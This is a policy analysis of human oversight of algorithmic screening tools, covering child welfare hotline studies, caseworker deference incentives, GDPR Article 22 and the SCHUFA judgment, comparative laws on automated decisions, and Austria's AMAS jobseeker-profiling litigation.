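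Cheng and colleagues studied the same hotline to find out whether workers reduced racial gaps in the tool's recommendations. The county later supplied updated data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. The revised shares of children selected for investigation were:

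| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been, but hardly less unequal than decisions made before the tool was introduced. This supports the view that workers stopped the tool from widening the gap, but gives little reason to think that the two together narrowed it. The tool's decisions alone would also have led to investigations of 58 per cent of all children, more than the workers' decisions did, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap.

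A smaller gap does not prove that decisions were more accurate either. The original analysis found the tool 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers using it, while the new one found it 2 points less accurate, so Stapleton and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the tool or the workers did better. They add that the comparison measures how well workers predict the outcomes chosen for the tool, which are not the outcomes the workers are trying to predict.

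*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care, and they did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Children in this group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall.

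The teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so the benefit did not come from following the score. Their discussion notes suggest that the score helped them concentrate on what it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The trial is strong evidence that access to the tool helped, but the evidence that the teams' departures from it helped is less direct. For legal and practical reasons, the researchers could not test the algorithm on its own, so they estimated how it would have performed and concluded that the teams probably did better.

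Discretion can also make outcomes worse. Lee and colleagues describe research finding that judges in Kentucky replaced the recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### What makes people defer more or less

Caseworkers can follow advice with one click, but their workload limits how often they can check it first. A caseworker with forty files to finish in four hours has six minutes for each. If it takes fifteen minutes to find out whether an applicant's tax record is out of date, they can do that for only a few applicants. The research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggests that time pressure and complex tasks can both increase over-reliance on advice.

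A tool can also reduce the workload. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score may have saved the teams some effort searching through a family's history, leaving them more time to discuss the current report. The improvement was concentrated in the more complex cases, where overworked staff might otherwise be most tempted to defer.

A caseworker who sees "refuse" before opening a file may look for reasons to refuse. If caseworkers must first write down a provisional decision, they have to form their own view, and the city gets a record of it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested both orders in two experiments in which participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice affected participants' judgement.

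If caseworkers have to judge each file before seeing the advice, they can no longer use it to save time on straightforward files, and the cut-off rises if they read fewer files. The city could limit the extra work by hiding the advice at first in only a random sample of cases.

Caseworkers may feel safer agreeing with a tool even when they have doubts, because they can point to the tool if its advice is bad but have to explain the mistake alone if they reject good advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy studied how the public assigns blame, using two survey experiments about judges with three representative US samples. They found no support for the blame effects they had expected, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm.

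This suggests that officials may have less to fear from the public than people often suppose. But a caseworker may worry more about a manager than about public opinion, and may defer to the advice because of a fear that turns out to be unfounded. Accountability can also make people less likely to defer. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people must answer for. People responsible for the whole decision have a reason to check the advice, while those questioned only when they depart from it have a reason to agree.

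**Reasons required only for disagreement.** Many offices would consider it sensible to ask caseworkers to explain why they rejected a recommendation. If they need no explanation for accepting one, however, the rule makes disagreement more expensive. Let p be the caseworker's estimate of the probability that the tool is wrong about a file. Let v be the value they place on getting the decision right, and c the cost of explaining a departure, both measured in minutes of effort. Departing gives them a probability p of being right, and following gives them 1 − p, so they gain from departing only if:

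(2p − 1) · v > c, which means p > 1/2 + c / (2v)

If rejecting the tool's recommendation takes no extra work, the caseworker does so whenever they think it is more likely wrong than right. If a correct decision is worth 30 minutes of work to them and explaining a rejection takes 15, they reject the recommendation only when they are more than 75 per cent sure it is wrong. A caseworker who is 70 per cent sure that Ana deserves the grant will therefore follow a recommendation to refuse it, and the city will record that they agreed with the tool.

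Allegheny's approval rule created a similar imbalance, because workers needed a supervisor's consent to drop a flagged case but not to pursue it. They still declined to investigate about a third of the cases the rule covered. The rule and the scores were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise in investigations.

An office may want this imbalance. Failing to investigate a child in danger can be much worse than an unnecessary visit, so it may be right to require a worker to be more confident before dropping a flagged case. In Ana's city, the same kind of rule would work against the applicant whenever the tool recommended refusal. The city could instead require caseworkers to explain every refusal briefly, whatever the tool had advised, and let them award grants without an explanation.

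## When the law counts a recommendation as a decision

Several laws make a person's rights depend on how much a screening tool influenced the outcome. Someone may have a right to an explanation, or to have a person review their case, if the tool made the decision, but may have neither right if it only advised. Legislators differ widely on how much influence is enough for these rights to apply.

### The three conditions in Article 22

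Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effect is serious enough.

A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's legal position, as when an office ends their benefits. Refusing someone a loan or a job may not change their legal rights, but it can matter as much to them. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples.

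Article 22 permits such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. An operator whose process falls outside Article 22 avoids these duties, but the rest of the GDPR still applies.

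Regulators require a person's involvement to be meaningful for a decision to fall outside the article. They reject a literal reading of "solely", which would let a bank avoid the article by having a clerk copy the computer's answer into a letter. The German credit industry had a different argument for staying outside the article, based on the division of work between two companies.

### The SCHUFA judgment

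SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

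The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The Court of Justice answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

The court found all three conditions met. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its introductory text says that a decision may include a "measure", and the judges concluded that the concept was broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The second condition was met because software had produced the score. The third was met because the score significantly affects the borrower. For this, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases"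 when the score is insufficient.

The judges concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA could therefore be making automated decisions even though it never granted or refused a loan.

Under this reasoning, the third condition matters much more than the second. Software calculates every such score without human help, so almost any score is "solely automated" when considered alone. The result then depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score. The mere presence of a loan officer no longer protects the agency, but a careful one may still matter, because a bank whose officers often lend to people with low scores isn't letting the score determine the outcome.

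The court also said that SCHUFA's account of its role would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's calculation would be mere preparation and Article 22 would not apply to it. OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the score's logic, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't have that information. The judges described this as a risk of circumventing the article.

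Under the judgment, an agency whose credit scores play a determining role needs one of the three exceptions, but credit scoring itself is not banned. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's statute on scoring was sufficient, partly because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

### What the judgment leaves open

The court did not say how strong the bank's reliance has to be. A score that leads to refusal 97 per cent of the time probably plays a determining role, but the judgment gives little guidance about one that does so 70 per cent of the time.

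A high refusal rate also doesn't show that the score caused the refusals. Suppose a bank refuses 960 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, and its loan officers would have refused 900 of them based on income and existing debts alone. If the score never turned a refusal into a loan, it changed the outcome for 60 applicants. That is 6% of the 1,000 applicants, but 60% of the 100 who would have received loans without the score. The court did not have to choose between these two ways of measuring influence, but the choice could change the result in another case.

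The SCHUFA ruling also did not settle whether the same reasoning covers a tool used inside one organisation. SCHUFA calculated the scores and the banks decided on the loans, whereas an employer that runs its own ranking tool both ranks the applicants and decides. The judges tied their warning about circumvention to a situation with "three stakeholders", the borrower, the agency and the bank. One reason for the ruling is weaker when the employer does both, because it can't send an applicant elsewhere for an explanation.

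The determining-role test seems best read as also covering an organisation that uses its own scores, because the court's broad definition of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations are involved. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the test by calling its ranking "preparatory", as SCHUFA in effect described its scores. An Austrian court has since applied the test to a score that the public employment service calculated for its own advisers.

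The question matters mainly to applicants above the cut-off. If nobody looks at an application below it, the refusal is solely automated on any ordinary reading, even without the SCHUFA judgment. Applicants need that judgment when a manager has considered them but they suspect the manager merely followed the score.

The ruling also makes a credit agency's legal position depend on what its clients do. The same score could count as an automated decision if a bank refuses nearly every low scorer, and as ordinary information if a more cautious bank investigates each one. The agency may not know which kind of client it has. It could ask its clients to promise a proper review, but it would have little way to check that they did one.

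In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new version would have listed the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

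Governments then appear to have dropped the idea. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was a revised draft for member states to discuss. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that it no longer seemed to include the change to the structure of Article 22. The European Parliament must also agree to any amendment. There has been no sign since that a new Article 22 has become law, so the 2016 wording and the SCHUFA judgment remain the guide in December 2026.

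### How other laws draw the line

**The United Kingdom.** British law used to contain the same Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with a provision under which a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also specify by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

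The Data (Use and Access) Act changed the rules for automated decisions more than it changed the definition of one. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Operators can generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

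The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO's draft guidance would give "decision" a broad meaning. This matters because British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit.

The EU AI Act classifies a tool chiefly by its intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, and specifically software that analyses and filters job applications. The developer of a high-risk tool must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

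Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The tool must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or merely preparing for an assessment. A vendor could easily describe CV ranking as preparation, since a manager makes the assessment afterwards.

But a tool that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to analyse or predict someone's performance at work, which a CV-ranking tool normally does. The vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that a manager makes the final decision.

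These rules, including the exemption, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Member states' representatives confirmed the agreement on the amendment on 13 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so the law applies only when an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

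Small changes in weighting can therefore determine whether the law applies. An employer might give the software's score 30 per cent of the marks, the degree 25, the interview 25 and experience 20. The score is the heaviest criterion, so the law covers the tool. If the employer raises experience to 31 per cent and reduces the degree and the interview to make room, the score still counts for 30 per cent, but experience now outweighs it and the law no longer covers the tool on that ground.

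California's privacy regulations take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business substantially replaces it by using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

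The privacy rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. California's separate rules on employment discrimination use a much wider definition, which includes systems that only facilitate a human decision. An employer not covered by the privacy rules may therefore still have duties under the discrimination rules.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

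Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially" influences a consequential decision. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options.

The state attorney general has to write the detailed rules. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for when an output is too minor to count. Under Standard 1, only an output with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact would be too minor. Under Standard 2, an output could also be too minor if other information played a significantly larger role. If a score made up a fifth of a manager's assessment, the law would cover it under Standard 1 but might not under Standard 2.

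Under both standards, the state would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, it was consistent with the outcome, and either the decision-maker saw it or the employer used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. The employer could then produce evidence to the contrary.

An interim draft of 6 October uses Standard 2, the higher threshold, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026). The department held a public hearing on 26 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January. It is likely, but not certain, that the final rules will use the same standard.

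An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, imposes extra safeguards on a US federal agency's AI when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. That wording seems to require that the output be one of the main reasons for the decision.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets a much lower threshold. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a federal department must follow the directive even if it uses a system only for advice. The department must assess the system's likely impact, and its other duties increase with that impact. Neither instrument binds private employers.

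From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The second condition extends the duty to programs that give advice. The organisation has to publish only a general description.

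### One CV-ranking tool under nine tests

Suppose the employer with 10,000 applications for its graduate scheme operates in all these places and is large enough for California's rules to apply. Its tool uses machine learning to score each CV, ranks the applicants and recommends whether to interview each one. Managers read the top 1,000 applications. For the US federal and Canadian tests, suppose a federal department uses the same tool in this way.

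Ben ranks 5,000th and receives a standard rejection without anyone opening his application. Carla ranks 800th, with a recommendation against an interview. A manager sees the recommendation, reads her whole application, decides that she lacks a necessary qualification and rejects her. The table gives the most likely result for each.

| Law | Wording of the test | In effect | Ben, whom nobody considers | Carla, whom a manager considers |
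|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | "based solely on automated processing" | Since 2018 | Covered | Only if the score had a determining role |
| UK | "no meaningful human involvement" | Since February 2026 | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | "materially influencing the outcome", but profiling always counts | From December 2027 | Covered | Covered |
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | Enforced since 2023 | Covered | Only if the score outweighed or overruled everything else |
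| California privacy rules | "substantially replace" | From January 2027 | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | From January 2027 | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |
| US federal agencies | "principal basis" | Since April 2025 | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Canadian federal departments | "assists or replaces" | Since 2019 | Covered | Covered |
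| Australia | "substantially and directly related" | From 10 December 2026 | Covered | Probably covered |

All nine tests cover the tool's use on Ben, because nobody considered anything about him except its ranking. The tests give different results for Carla. So the differences in wording are mostly about deference, and they matter much less for people a tool screens out.

Under the AI Act, and in practice in New York, an employer or developer must comply for the tool as a whole. Once the New York employer uses its ranking to screen out Ben, the employer needs a bias audit of the tool and must also notify applicants in Carla's position.

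Ben's case is an example of the selective automation that Binns and Veale describe, because a manager considered Carla's application and nobody considered Ben's. This is true even though an employer could argue that his case is different because its managers chose from the whole pool and ran out of time.

Employers often seem to make this mistake in good faith. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the ICO found that most of the employers it studied thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, although the evidence showed that they were making solely automated ones. Such an employer could understand correctly what happens to Carla and wrongly assume that the same happens to Ben. The ICO's draft assessment of its new guidance (ICO, 2026) also mentions inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement.

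Colorado's draft rules address Ben's case more directly than most rules do. Their presumption covers outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees, so it applies even though no manager saw his score. Under Standard 2, the employer would normally rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had reviewed substantial other information, but nobody reviewed any about Ben.

The draft rules also accept other documented factors that decide a case on their own, such as a minimum grade. This would help an employer that had rejected Ben for his degree result, but it should not help one that had rejected him for scoring below 64 on the tool, because that cut-off is based on the tool's output.

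The protection Ben gains from being covered varies widely. In the EU, the employer can reject him this way only if one of the exceptions applies. In Britain, the employer can go ahead, but Ben can ask for a person to intervene. In New York, the employer must publish a summary of its bias audit and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

In Colorado, the employer has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the tool played, and must offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 9,000 rejected applicants may well say that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

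California generally requires an employer to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools used only to assess whether someone can do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. Ben may therefore be told about the tool but have no right to avoid it. In Australia, he gets only the general description in the employer's privacy policy.

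Carla's legal position would be different if her manager had clicked "reject" without opening her application. The British and Californian tests would then cover her, as would the GDPR, even without the SCHUFA judgment. The Colorado employer could not rebut the presumption by pointing to an independent review. But Carla would receive the same letter and could not tell from it whether her manager had opened her application.

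### Weighing broad tests against narrow ones

Colorado's statute excludes calculators, databases and any spreadsheet that needs human analysis and doesn't use machine learning, so the criticism that broad tests cover every spreadsheet is, taken literally, wrong about Colorado. New York's law also lists spreadsheets among its exclusions. The GDPR and Canada's directive have no such list, and a simple spreadsheet formula that rejected everyone below a certain grade could fall under either.

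That result is defensible. If a formula rejects Ben and nobody reads his application, he is no better off because the software was simple. A list of exempt products also invites disputes about labels. It is more useful to distinguish software that arranges information from software that evaluates people or removes them from consideration. A manager who sorts a spreadsheet by surname and then reads every row has not used it to decide anything.

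Industry groups raise a more serious objection to Colorado's presumption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argues that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that a decision-maker sees and happens to agree with. Crenshaw objects to the presumption in the interim draft on the same grounds, and adds that it penalises accuracy. If a tool and a manager both correctly rate Carla as unqualified, their agreement triggers the presumption even though the tool did not change the decision.

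The objection is logically correct, because a manager who agrees with the tool might have made the same decision without it, which is also why override rates are so hard to interpret. If a manager would have agreed with the tool on 900 of 1,000 files anyway, the presumption could arise in all 900. In practice it burdens the employer less than this suggests, because the employer has to explain a decision and offer a review only when the outcome is adverse, and it can rebut the presumption. The employer also controls the evidence, since it can ask managers to record a provisional view before they see the score, while Carla cannot find out what her manager would have decided without it.

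Standard 1 listed such a record as evidence that could rebut the presumption. The test under Standard 2 is instead whether a decision-maker with authority and expertise reviewed substantial other information and reached a result consistent with it. Someone who defers to the recommendation can meet this test. A hiring manager who read every CV but followed a biased recommendation, as Wilson and colleagues' participants usually did, could probably satisfy it, because almost any choice among similarly qualified candidates is consistent with their CVs.

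The higher threshold therefore addresses the complaint about coincidental agreement, but it also leaves some recommendations that do influence decisions outside the law. EPIC, a privacy organisation, reports that consumer groups have asked for stronger rules. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wants Colorado to move closer to California, and proposes a presumption that the law doesn't cover general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

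CCIA's proposal shows the danger of narrow tests. An employer can grant a reviewer formal authority with almost no effort, but careful review takes a lot of time. Reading the 9,000 applications below the cut-off at three minutes each would take 450 hours, while clicking "reject" on each at five seconds a click would take 12.5 hours. If a regulator accepted the clicks as human involvement, the employer could avoid the rules with less than two days' work.

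California's regulations require the reviewer to analyse the output and any other relevant information, so a token review isn't enough. Britain's test also excludes token review. Both rules are hard to enforce because the employer usually decides for itself whether its reviewers do enough, and an applicant who never learns about the tool has no reason to challenge that judgement.

Narrow tests give employers a reason to provide real human review, because an employer that pays for it falls outside the rules. Critics of these tests tend to overlook this advantage. Canada's definition covers a department whether or not it reviews every case carefully. Crenshaw similarly argues that Colorado's presumption weakens the incentive to conduct human review. A broad test can preserve the incentive if careful review reduces the operator's duties while keeping the operator within the law's scope.

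A test can also reasonably be broader when the duties it triggers are lighter. Australia can extend its duty to advisory tools without much burden because the duty requires only a description in a privacy policy. If the GDPR's prohibition covered every tool that assists a decision, ordinary office software would be unlawful unless an exception applied. A broad test makes most sense for duties such as telling people about a tool and keeping records of its use, because without those neither Carla nor a regulator can find out whether the manager's review was real. A prohibition needs a narrower test, though Ben's rejection would still meet it.

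## What makes human involvement meaningful

A manager might click "reject" without opening an application, or might read all of it and be free to disagree with the tool. Many reviews fall between these extremes, so regulators have tried to break meaningful human involvement into conditions that an office can check.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is a detailed attempt to explain what makes human involvement meaningful. It is a consultation draft from March 2025, and Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the authority's guidelines that July. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers many of the same topics in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

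Together the two documents suggest six conditions. A reviewer needs the authority to depart from the advice, the competence to judge it, information beyond the score, enough time, and freedom from penalty. The review must also come before the outcome takes effect.

### The six conditions

People who oversee an automated system must be able to use their authority in practice as well as hold it formally. The Dutch draft gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has explained to the manager how to correct the system.

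A competent reviewer could decide the case without the tool, and knows roughly how it works and when it is likely to be wrong. Few people may have both kinds of knowledge in a specialised field such as medicine, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that a team could share the review. The EDPS recommends showing trainees examples of the tool's failures, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias.

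Explanations of a tool's output are a less reliable aid. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They chose less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Reviewers who have only the tool's input data have little basis for disagreeing with its output. With more information, a person may recognise that a suspiciously large sum is a misplaced comma, or that an address is missing because the applicant's address is protected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that the decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot take such facts into account. But it cautions that collecting more personal data intrudes on people, and that asking them further questions can itself affect them significantly.

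The Dutch authority sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests working through several cases with reviewers to see how long the cases take, and asking how many cases reviewers have to finish each day. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver has broken the law.

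Fear of a penalty can discourage staff from correcting a system's decisions, as Poland's job centres show. Between 2014 and 2019, they used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Staff could change a person's category but rarely did. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped design the tool told them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Fear was probably not the only cause. The EDPS adds that staff had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

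The last condition is that human review happens early enough to prevent harm. If a family loses its rent grant in March and an official restores it in June, the family has gone three months without the money, even if the review was careful. The EDPS makes the same criticism of offices that check a sample of completed decisions, since the harm may already have happened.

A human review can come too late to have much influence, even if it happens before the final decision. The Dutch authority compares software that labels a pupil a "slacker" with software that gives a teacher several facts from which to draw a conclusion. The label leaves the teacher less to decide, although a thorough analysis by the teacher could still be meaningful.

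A reviewer needs all six conditions on the same file. If each held in 90 per cent of files, independently of the others, all six would hold in 53 per cent (0.9⁶). In practice the failures probably cluster, because an office short of staff is likely to be short of training time too. Clustering would raise the overall figure but leave the worst-run offices with very little meaningful review.

### Where the regulators differ

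California's definition requires understanding, analysis and authority, but does not list time or freedom from penalty separately. The missing time condition may not matter much, because a manager who spends five seconds on a file cannot have analysed it. Freedom from penalty is harder to infer from the listed requirements. Carla's manager might analyse her application properly, conclude that she deserves an interview, and still reject her because the last person who overruled the software got into trouble. Whether that manager had "authority" would depend on whether a regulator looked beyond the job description.

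The ICO applies its test for meaningful involvement to each applicant separately and does not count the people who designed the tool. The EDPS accepts that human oversight can take place before a tool is used, but its paper focuses on people who can intervene while the tool is running.

The EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight also has a different purpose from Article 22. It requires that a person's active involvement improve the quality of decisions, whereas Article 22 concerns whether a decision was solely automated. Participants in the Swiss experiment whose predictions were slightly worse when they could adjust the algorithm's estimates had real influence, which is what matters for Article 22, but their involvement would not meet the EDPS's definition. The EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so this difference is not a conflict over the law.

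The EDPS also says that reviewers should have "fitting intentions", a condition the other definitions mostly leave implicit. It cites a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

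An office can inspect the instructions that influence its reviewers' motives, though it can hardly inspect the motives themselves. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an insurer's agent who tells reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Those reviewers might have plenty of time, full access to the file and the power to overrule the software, and still give policyholders little protection from it.

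### Austria's system for profiling jobseekers

Austria's courts spent almost five years considering the labour market opportunities assistance system (AMAS), in which a person was supposed to see every case. The Austrian public employment service (AMS) began developing it in 2016 to estimate how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period.

The model used ten kinds of information, including age group, sex, education, health limitations, caring duties and the state of the local job market. It did not use information about motivation, addiction, debts or housing, according to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023).

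AMAS used its estimate to put each jobseeker in one of three groups. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing trade, describes what each received:

| Estimated chances | Support |
|---|---|
| High | Help focused on finding a job quickly |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to every service |
| Low | 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

Jobseekers whom AMAS wrongly placed in the high group might miss help they needed, and those it wrongly placed in the low group might lose a course that would have qualified them for skilled work. Counsellors made the final decision and could move people between groups.

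In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from 1 January 2021, when its use was due to become compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the profiling needed explicit authorisation in law. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but objected that nobody outside the AMS could enforce those guidelines. It also thought that counsellors might sometimes rely on the score alone.

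The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and noted that the guidelines were binding within the AMS. The guidelines required counsellors to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide for themselves.

The authority had also argued that shorter appointments would lead counsellors to adopt the score routinely. The court did not decide whether this was true, because it considered the lawfulness of the system a separate question from whether the AMS made sure that staff used it properly. It could therefore find that counsellors made the decisions, without examining whether they would have time to do so.

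The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled this ruling on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It agreed that existing law allowed the AMS to process the data in general. But whether Article 22 applied depended on how far the score determined which group a person joined, and in particular on whether it largely did so. The counsellors' final say did not settle this, because the bank in the SCHUFA case had the final say too.

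The judges accepted that training and guidelines might show that counsellors did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be the decisive factor. The lower court had not established what else counsellors considered or how much weight they gave it, so the judges sent the case back for a hearing. If the score was decisive, the employment service (AMS) would need a law authorising use of the score with proper safeguards, and the judges saw no such provision in the service's own statute.

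On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the court relied on several features of the system:

- Counsellors interviewed every jobseeker before assessing them. Their training told them to look for things the model left out, such as debts, motivation and the details of a qualification, because the model recognised only three levels of education.
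- They could read an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check a doubtful one.
- If a counsellor corrected a result, the software could not change it back.
- The AMS tracked corrections, so that it could intervene if counsellors routinely accepted the scores.
- Each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The court concluded that counsellors had the authority, and sometimes a duty, to depart from the score, and that their involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

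Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but that an extraordinary one remained possible. It is unclear whether the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) attempted one. The table of contents of its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), does not list the case, but the report might not cover every appeal.

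### Whether written rules prove practice

The ruling came too late to save AMAS. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* (2025), AMS head Johannes Kopf said that the ban had forced the service to delete all its work on the system in autumn 2020, losing almost everything gained from an investment of about €2.5 million, and that the AMS would not revive it. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting AMAS's "continued use", and PPC Land says that a voluntary pilot went on during the dispute, but Kopf's account is more direct evidence.

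The court was therefore judging how counsellors would have used a system that had never operated nationwide and, according to Kopf, no longer existed. It found "no indications" that they would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a machine's recommendations without using their discretion, but the court considered the AMS's precautions sufficient.

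Poland's experience supports the authority's concern. Its job centres also sorted people into three groups and let staff change the result, but staff seldom did. The Austrian plan was better in one important way, because the AMS intended to look for counsellors who never corrected a profile, whereas Polish staff expected to have to justify any correction they made. A log of corrections can encourage or discourage independent judgement, depending on which staff managers question. But AMAS never ran long enough at full scale to show whether Austrian managers would have used their log as planned.

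Some written rules are better evidence than others. If the software cannot overwrite a correction, that protection works in every case, however busy the office is, whereas a rule that counsellors must form their own view works only if they have the time and confidence to follow it. The table compares the AMS's precautions with records that would help to test them.

| Condition | Precaution in AMAS | Evidence from practice |
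|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the result, which the software could not reverse | How often counsellors changed a group, and in which direction |
| Competence | Training | Share of known errors that counsellors caught |
| Information | Interview and explanation of the score | Case notes on facts that the model left out |
| Time | Compulsory interview | Length of interviews |
| Freedom from penalty | Monitoring for routine acceptance | Treatment of counsellors who often disagreed |
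| Review before effect | Interview before the assessment | Dates of the interview and the group assignment |

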